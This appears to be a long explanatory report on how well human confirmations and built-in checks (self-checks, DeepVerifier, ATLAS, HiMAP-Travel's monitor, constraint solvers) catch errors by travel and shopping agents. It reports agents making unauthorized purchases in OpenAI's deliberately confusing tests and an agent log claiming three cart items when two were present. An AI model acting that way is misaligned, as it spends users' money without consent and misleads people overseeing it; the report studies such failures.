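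GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of transactions in July, yet it still had a 7.4% rate of unauthorized transactions in this test with the policy in place. The two measures aren't the same, but an agent that reliably asks in simple cases can evidently fail to ask when the instructions are unclear.

Astra's 4.3% is the most relevant figure for current products, since OpenAI's dots launched on that model and the policy is the default for users. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the figure isn't the rate at which dots make unauthorized purchases in ordinary use. It also doesn't cover purchases that a user approves by mistake, such as a ticket for the wrong train.

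### People trusted good and bad plans equally

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people do when an agent shows them its plan. The study, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, had 248 participants each work through six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights between London and Amsterdam, and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation.

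The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could only watch, one could edit the plan, one approved or corrected each action, and one did both. The agent's original plans were flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the other three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, an average of 87% of participants trusted the correct plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones, based on the published figures. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable because those plans could still work. The credit card plan, for example, succeeded 78% of the time without any user involvement. The clearest failure was the currency plan, which put two exchanges into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. It never succeeded without edits, yet 89% of one group and 80% of the other trusted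 it.

The next table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Watched only | Approved each action | Edited the plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing corrected a few of the currency exchanges but introduced errors into some of the alarms, where the original plan had been correct. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but one participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

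Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent carrying it out usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could intervene, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, so most still ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, user involvement made no consistent difference to the results, but it made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

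GPT-3.5's success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but people's responses to plausible plans may change more slowly. The participants had little at stake, since the money in the tasks wasn't theirs and each correct result earned them a bonus of only £0.05. Parents spending $700 of their own money would probably check a plan more carefully.

### An aquarium pass and a list of green ticks

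Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking a newer agent on tasks closer to a family's everyday planning. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, shows its steps and screenshots, and asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

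Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't on the official website.

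Another task was to put a pizza in an online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A user can't catch this kind of error by reading the agent's own account of its work.

The researchers then designed a display to make such errors easier to find. It listed the requirements of the task and marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted. Below that it listed the agent's assumptions, and every entry linked to the evidence. In the final study, 12 new participants judged whether finished answers were correct, half of them with the old display and half with the new one. (Each person used both displays, on different tasks.)

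Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. Counts calculated from the published averages show that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one.

People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display. The green ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a tick. A list based on independent evidence might work better. The study had 12 participants, so these differences are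 uncertain.

### Attention fades after a success

The largest of the 2026 experiments used programming, where researchers can establish exactly whether the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants knew these checks covered only basic functions.

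Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. Those who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

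Visible failures made people look more closely, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, and the overall resolution rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the effect needs a larger test.

It does fit what 12 regular AI users told the same researchers in interviews. One described checking the system's work at first, then letting it work alone once it had proved reliable. Others mentioned skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. Some did this deliberately on unimportant tasks, which can be a sensible use of time.

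A reliable shopping agent would give people the same reason to stop checking its purchases. If one purchase in 50 is bad, the user approves 49 good ones for every bad one. As the agent improves, bad purchases become rarer, but users may become more likely to approve each one, which would make losses fall more slowly than the error rate.

With these results, the formula at the start of the section gives a much lower figure than OpenAI's 90%. If the agent asks before 98% of purchases, confirmations prevent about 53% of bad purchases when users catch 13 of 24 errors, as with Magentic-UI, and about 39% when they catch 28 of 71, as in the programming study. Neither figure is a forecast for shopping, because both studies used errors that were hard to see. A wrong email recipient, for example, is easier to spot because the name is on the screen.

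### Fewer requests, at better moments

One way to keep people's attention is to ask for confirmation less often, but at points where an answer can still save work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared this approach with the common practice of asking only at the end. The researchers first observed eight people, who regularly dealt with errors by checking the agent's work, diagnosing the problem, correcting it and then having the agent redo the later steps. They used this pattern to build a model that places confirmations where they should save the most time.

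In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate confirmations, and tasks took 13.54% less time. This supports asking the family about the 8:10 train before the agent chooses a museum slot and a hotel to suit it. But neither result measures the share of errors people catch, and people can approve an extra request carelessly even when it saves time overall.

Some of the newest models are already more likely to interrupt users. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and that it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies welcomed questions about unclear requests, and two wanted the questions grouped into one interruption.

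### What a confirmation request should show

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to delete all the emails under a certain label. Operator replies that it has selected them and is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. It doesn't say how many emails there are or whether the user could recover them. Operator would pass the confirmation test by asking this question, but the user would have little information for deciding whether to approve the deletion.

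For a booking, the request should contain whatever the user needs to recognize a mistake and know what it would cost. The table lists the main elements and how far the user studies above tested them.

| What to show | Mistake it could expose | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Total price, with every fee | A cheap item with expensive delivery | Not tested separately |
| Items, quantities, dates and times | An extra item or the wrong weekend | He and colleagues showed the details of each action, but didn't test different ways of showing them |
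| Cancellation terms and deadline | A purchase the user can't undo | Not tested separately |
| Requirements, marked as met, unknown or contradicted | A museum slot nobody has confirmed | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this together with the next two: faster checking, no more errors caught, more confidence in wrong answers |
| Assumptions | A wrong guess about a child's age | Tested as part of the same display |
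| Links to the evidence | A price from an old page | Tested as part of the same display |
| A way to change the proposal | A choice between two bad options | Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for this; its effect wasn't measured |

The price, date and cancellation lines are worth including even without an experiment, because people can't correct a charge or date they haven't seen. It is less clear how prominent each line should be, or how many lines people will read before they stop. Being able to review an order also doesn't always prevent mistakes, since Matt Smith could review his cart and still bought the 72 eggs.

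For the family's train tickets, a request might look like this:

> **Buy four return tickets for $180, including all fees?**
> Out Saturday at 8:10, back Sunday. No refunds.
> This price assumes that both children are under 12. If one is older, the total is $210.
> Not confirmed: four places at the museum at 11:00.
> Buy / Change something / Check the museum first

The third line states what a wrong guess about the children's ages would cost. The fourth covers a problem that an ordinary payment screen omits because the railway doesn't know why the family is traveling. An agent that has already checked the museum's calendar can drop the fourth line, so the parent has less to read.

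The source of these details matters as much as the wording. If the agent writes the request from its own notes, it will repeat any wrong total in them, as with the pizza order that was one item short. A program could instead copy the price, date and quantity from the seller's checkout page. The agent would still have to list its own assumptions, and it can list only the ones it has noticed.

A direct test of this would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant a wrong date, a missing fee or a non-refundable fare in some bookings, change one line of the approval request at a time, and count how many people stop the purchase. Most of the bookings would have to be correct so that approving them became as routine as it is at home.

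## Trials of checks built into the agent

A confirmation step relies on the user to notice mistakes. Developers can also build a check into the agent to run before the user sees the plan. Researchers measure what such a check adds by running the same agent with and without it.

### When a model marks its own work

The easiest check is to ask the model to review its own plan. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested this with GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to stack blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the moves.

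GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a second prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again using its criticism and all its earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program checked the answer. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind ended with a correct answer.

| Puzzle | First answer | Self-check | Program names the first error | Program only accepts or rejects, fresh start each time |
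|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The self-check made three of the four results worse. In the last column, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer. This preserved most of the benefit, since GPT-4 could often produce a right answer eventually even though it couldn't recognize one.

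In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and then replaced them with worse ones. A short calculation shows when a check like this does harm. Let $p$ be the share of plans that are right, $r$ the share of right plans that the check rejects, and $a$ the share of wrong plans that it accepts. Among the plans that pass the check, the share that are right is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)a}$$

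With GPT-4's rates on Blocksworld, the share of correct answers rises from 40% before the check to about 75% among those that pass. On graph coloring it falls from 16% to about 11%, so an answer that passed the check would be less trustworthy than an unchecked one. Passing a check makes an answer more trustworthy only if the check is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports much better results. Self-checks raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld planning problems from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With a perfect checking program instead of self-checks, accuracy would have reached 91.5%.

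The improvement depended mostly on how the request to check was worded. The successful prompt gave the model the rules and told it to take each move in order, look up what the move requires, decide whether those requirements hold, and write down the resulting position. On 1,000 slightly larger problems, this raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%, using about six model calls per problem. A prompt that only asked for a careful evaluation raised it from 56.1% to 57.5%. A travel version of the successful prompt would have the agent go through Saturday hour by hour, writing down where each family member is and which tickets they hold. But in Blocksworld the model gets every rule and the complete starting position, and no traveler can provide all of that for a trip.

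Both studies used models that predate today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 2026 evidence on reasoning models is mixed. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that even advanced ones often struggle to tell whether their own runs succeeded unless they have the correct answer, so its developers added self-checking to their model's training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after such training. More thinking can also make answers worse. In one planning domain in *SafeInferCom* (2026), 84.4% of a mid-sized model's failed answers came after it had already written a valid plan.

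So training can improve self-checking, but a model that plans well may still check its own work poorly. None of these works reruns the GPT-4 puzzles on a leading 2026 model, so it's unclear how much of the 2024 result still holds. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares self-correction with external or stronger feedback across arithmetic, common sense, planning and programming. External or stronger feedback beat the baseline in every comparison the survey lists, while self-correction often lowered the score.

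### DeepVerifier: a few questions that a source can answer

A research agent can get outside evidence by looking things up again. Repeating the whole investigation takes a lot of computation and can repeat the original mistake, so DeepVerifier, a system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, checks only the weakest points. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built it from a taxonomy of failures, which they describe in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*. To build the taxonomy, they ran an agent on 90 tasks, and two annotators compared the failed runs with human solutions and sorted the 555 errors they found into five classes and 13 subclasses. The largest class was trouble finding sources, followed by faulty reasoning, which includes premature conclusions.

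The taxonomy then serves as a rubric for checking new runs:

1. A model summarizes the run, listing each source the agent visited and what it took from it. The original runs averaged 8.2 million tokens, far too many for a model to reread.
2. The model compares the summary with the taxonomy and lists suspicious behavior, such as relying on a secondary source.
3. It writes up to three questions that a source could settle, such as whether a certain page supports a certain claim.
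4. A second agent searches the web for the answers.
5. A judge model scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the judge writes instructions for another attempt, and it includes the right answer if the search happened to find it.
6. The first agent tries again, until the judge accepts its answer or it reaches a limit.

DRIFT, the auditor that tracks claims through a run, relies on the evidence already in the record, while DeepVerifier can detect when the evidence itself is wrong.

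The team measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones on 90 web tasks from GAIA, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of the checker | Wrong answers caught, out of 42 | Right answers rejected, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |
| Without the web search | 6 | 0 |
| With web search, but without targeted questions | 20 | 3 |

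The judge caught obvious breakdowns without the search but accepted unsupported claims that were stated confidently. When the second agent didn't have the targeted questions, it tended to solve the whole task again and make the same mistakes.

The effect on final answers was smaller. On all 165 GAIA tasks, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to 59% by the tenth. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% at best. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. The best-round figures slightly overstate the benefit, because a user doesn't know in advance which round will be best.

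Part of the difference arises because the agent may fail again after the check catches an error. Each round also sends some right answers back for revision. A travel product could instead show the rejected plan with a warning. In the 90-task test, 38 of the 50 answers that passed the check were right (76%), compared with 53% of all answers.

Wan and colleagues don't report the added time or tokens, but they limit both by asking at most three questions and stopping when the judge accepts the answer. The comparison also favors DeepVerifier, since the unchecked agent got only one attempt. Liang and colleagues rescued some failed runs just by restarting them, so extra attempts could explain some of DeepVerifier's gain too.

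### ATLAS: searching again when no plan fits

In the Michigan trip described earlier, the agent found no suitable room in Grand Rapids and kept the city anyway. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google Cloud that has a step for this situation. One part searches for travel options. A constraint manager lists conditions from the request, the search results and common sense. A planner drafts an itinerary, and a checker compares it with the list.

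If the plan breaks a condition, the planner revises it. If the checker concludes that no plan can work with the options found so far, a search advisor identifies what is missing and orders a new search. In one example, no lodging in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted children under ten, so the advisor suggested looking in another city.

The team tested each part on 180 TravelPlanner requests, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 20% of the basic agent's plans met every condition. One round of checking raised this to 29.4%, and three rounds to 31.1%. Allowing up to five new searches raised it to 44.4%. Without the constraint manager, the complete system reached only 30.0%. More rounds of checking soon stopped helping because the agent had often never found a fact it needed. DeepPlanning showed that more tool calls don't always improve plans, but the new searches in this system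 follow a diagnosis of what went wrong.

On the 1,000 test requests, the success rate rose from 19.5% to 35.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 10.4% to 18.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. For a five-day trip, the median planning time increased from 2.8 to 8.3 minutes, and the median output grew from about 1,400 to 19,300 tokens. A quarter of the five-day trips took more than 26 minutes to plan.

ATLAS's checker is a language model, so it is closer to a well-organized self-check than to a program that applies fixed rules. Its verdicts can be odd. For a trip from Pittsburgh to Baltimore, the first plan had the traveler drive both ways. The checker judged the return drive unsupported because the search had returned only the outbound drive, even though the list of conditions gave a round-trip driving cost of $40. The advisor then requested a search for flights. The second plan passed. It has the traveler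 leave Pittsburgh at 16:51 and drops the first day's sightseeing, although a late flight home allows more time on the last day.

The paper's headline result, an 84% success rate with live web search, depends on feedback that travelers could give only if they had checked the plan themselves. On the first attempt, ATLAS succeeded on 26.1% of the 180 requests and the basic agent on 21.1%. After the first and second attempts, the researchers told each system which conditions its plan had broken. ATLAS made better use of this feedback, reaching 83.9% while the basic agent reached 58.9%.

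### HiMAP-Travel: a shared record of money and bookings

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) uses a program called a monitor to enforce some of the rules while the agent is still planning. A coordinator divides the trip into days and suggests a budget for each, then several copies of the model plan different days at once. The monitor keeps a shared record of the money committed, the places already chosen and the type of transport between cities. It blocks any addition that would exceed the budget, repeat a venue or mix conflicting kinds of transport. If a copy can't make its day work, it reports the shortfall to the coordinator, which changes the division.

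On the TravelPlanner test set, HiMAP-Travel succeeded on 52.65% of requests and DeepTravel, which plans one day after another, on 43.98%, averaged over four runs. Both used the same model (Qwen3-8B), training method and tools. DeepTravel's success rate ranged from 32.5% to 50.4% across runs, so the size of HiMAP-Travel's advantage is uncertain, but even DeepTravel's best run fell below HiMAP-Travel's average.

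Removing only the monitor, a program that checks rules, from HiMAP-Travel lowered its success rate on the 180 validation requests from 52.8% to 43.2%. This is the cleanest measurement of how much a rule-checking program helps inside a travel agent. The monitor seems to help most on long runs. The day-by-day planner kept to the budget 98% of the time on the first day of a trip but only 42% on the fifth, when HiMAP-Travel kept to it 91% of the time.

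Planning a seven-day trip took 72 seconds, down from 190, but used 14,200 tokens, up from 12,300. It was faster because the agent planned up to three days at once. The team didn't measure how much time or how many tokens the monitor itself used.

The benefit to a traveler may be smaller than the gain in score, because TravelPlanner has some unusual rules. It fails a plan that visits the same restaurant twice or combines flying with driving. When Choi and colleagues told ATLAS about these two rules, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4%. HiMAP-Travel's monitor enforces both rules, so part of its gain comes from preventing things many travelers wouldn't mind.

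Bui and colleagues also report beating ATLAS by 17.65 points, but this doesn't show which check works better. They trained their model on 45 of the benchmark's tasks and compared it with ATLAS's published score, which came from a Gemini model without that training.

### Handing the trip to a solver

A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate a travel request into such conditions. The model first wrote the steps in ordinary language, then turned each one into code. The code collected flights, rooms and other options and passed them to the solver with the conditions. The model then wrote up the result as a plan.

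For the family's Saturday, let $t$ be the train, $m$ the start of the museum slot, and $c_t$, $c_m$ and $c_r$ the prices of the train, museum and room. With a 20-minute journey from the station, 15 minutes for early arrival and $150 for food, the conditions include

$$\text{arrival}(t) + 35 \text{ min} \le m, \qquad \text{seats}(t) \ge 4$$

$$\text{places}(m) \ge 4, \qquad c_t + c_m + c_r + 150 \le 700$$

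The solver considers the train, slot and room together, so it doesn't fix one choice first and plan the others around it. If the 8:10 train has only two seats left, no solution for a larger group can include it.

On TravelPlanner's test set, GPT-4 succeeded on 4.4% of requests when it had all the information and planned alone. With the solver, it succeeded on 90.2%, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 93.9%. About 98% of the plans each model delivered with the solver were correct. Most failures were requests that got no plan, which is much safer than getting a plausible but bad itinerary.

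The solver took 38 seconds on average, though 1.3% of requests hit a 30-minute limit. The team also had to write worked examples of how to express the benchmark's conditions as code. Choi and colleagues object that this approach assumes someone knows all the conditions in advance, while a real agent has to discover some of them as it searches.

When no plan exists, the solver can also report which conditions conflict. Hao and colleagues tested this with 39 impossible Christmas trips and simulated travelers who refused to change certain conditions. The system found an acceptable change in 78.6% of cases when it used the solver's reasons, compared with 25.2% when the language model made suggestions without the solver.

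### What a solver guarantees

A solver guarantees that the plan $x$ satisfies the encoded conditions $C$ according to the data $D$. The traveler needs a plan that satisfies their real requirements $R$ in the actual world $W$:

$$C(x, D) \text{ is true} \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad R(x, W) \text{ is true}$$

The guarantee holds for the actual trip only if $C$ captures what the traveler wants and $D$ is accurate on the day of travel. Suppose the agent translates 95% of requests correctly, and a plan depends on 12 facts that are each 99% likely to be true. If any mistranslation or false fact spoils the trip, the chance of a good plan is about $0.95 \times 0.99^{12} \approx 0.84$, even if the solver never makes a mistake.

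Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect errors in its database. If the data list the 11:00 museum slot as available, the solver will use it even if it isn't. Testing in a sandbox can also hide other gaps. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a route planner, avoids TravelPlanner and similar benchmarks because they supply travel times in a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out any routes.

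The damage from a translation error depends on what the model leaves out. When it leaves out a fact that makes the plan possible, as in *DUPLEX* (2026), the solver reports that no plan exists, and a person can at least see that something is wrong. When it leaves out a condition, the solver returns a plan that looks fine but may not meet that condition. In *U-Define* (2026), a user asked for the cook to get at least one snack during the cooking, but the translation required only a snack at some point. Similarly, a family that asks for lunch near the museum after the visit could get a plan that puts lunch before it.

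Ordinary people's requests are much harder to translate than a benchmark's standard wording. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected travel requests from people through questionnaires. Agents that combine a language model with formal reasoning satisfied 37.0% of them, against 2.6% for language models alone. The trips are also more complicated than those in Hao and colleagues' benchmark, so wording doesn't explain the whole drop from their 90%. But wording can still make a request harder to translate. One request mentions children who can't eat spicy food. The database has no entry for "suitable for these children", so the agent has to work out that this rules out Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants.

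### The family's weekend under each check

The next table shows each check applied to the three faults in the family's plan, one at a time. The entries are based on how the checks work, not on test results.

| Check | The 11:00 slot has sold out | The 8:10 has only two seats, so the family splits up | A 13-year-old is priced as a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, hour by hour | Misses it, because the agent's notes list the slot as free | Catches it: two people reach the museum after their slot begins | Misses it |
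| DeepVerifier | Catches it if one of the three questions leads to the museum's page | Probably catches it, but the new attempt still has to choose a better train | Misses it, because no web page gives the child's age |
| ATLAS | Catches it only if a search returns the ticket calendar | Probably catches it and can look for another train | Misses it, unless the list of conditions marks the ages as unknown |
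| HiMAP-Travel's monitor | Misses it, because it doesn't track museum places | Misses it, because it doesn't check times or seats | Misses it, because $670 is under budget |
| Solver | Misses it if the data are wrong | Catches it and chooses the 10:10 with the 1:00 slot | Misses it, because it uses the price for children under 12 |

The result in the last column is the least encouraging but the easiest to fix. Both checks could enforce the $700 limit, but they had the wrong prices. If the agent asks for the children's ages, the total becomes $710. The monitor would then reject the item that takes the plan over $700. The solver would look for a cheaper combination and, if it found none, report that the budget was the problem.

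### No trial counted losses

These trials measured solved puzzles, correct answers and plans that satisfied a benchmark's rules. None followed people who traveled or spent money on the plans, so the trials did not measure whether any of these checks saves travelers money or keeps a trip from failing.

A booking company could run such a trial by giving half its customers an agent with the check and the other half the same agent without it, then counting refunds, rebookings and missed reservations. If 2% of trips normally led to a loss and the check halved that, the trial would need about 2,300 trips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for a large booking site, but detecting rarer, more serious harms would take many more trips.

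The table below adds DeepRewind's commitment gate and OpenAI's confirmation policy for comparison. The models and tasks differ from row to row, so a larger improvement doesn't by itself mean a better check.

| Check | Error targeted | Measured effect | Setting | Added cost | Loss to a person measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, Stechly and colleagues | Any error in the answer | Correct answers: 40% to 55% on Blocksworld, 16% to 2% on graph coloring | Puzzles, GPT-4 | Up to 15 rounds | No |
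| Step-by-step self-check, Bohnet and colleagues | Moves that break a rule | Correct plans: 55.7% to 79.5% | Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 6 model calls per problem in total | No |
| DeepVerifier | Skipped verification and unsupported claims | Correct answers: 52% to 59% after ten rounds | GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to 3 questions per round; total not reported | No |
| ATLAS | Missed constraints and premature commitment | Plans meeting every condition: 19.5% to 35.0% | TravelPlanner, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median time for a five-day trip: 2.8 to 8.3 minutes | No |
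| HiMAP-Travel's monitor | Overspending, repeated venues and transport conflicts | Plans meeting every condition: 43.2% to 52.8% | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B | Not measured separately | No |
| Solver, Hao and colleagues | Choices that don't fit together | Plans meeting every condition: 4.4% to 90.2% | TravelPlanner, GPT-4 | 38 seconds of solving on average, plus preparation | No |
| DeepRewind's gate and rollback | Premature commitment | Insights recovered: 16.2% to 19.6% | Research reports, GPT-4o | 14% more time | No |
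| OpenAI's confirmation policy | Purchases without approval | Unauthorized transactions: 38.0% to 7.4% | Deliberately confusing workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | Interruptions for the user | No |
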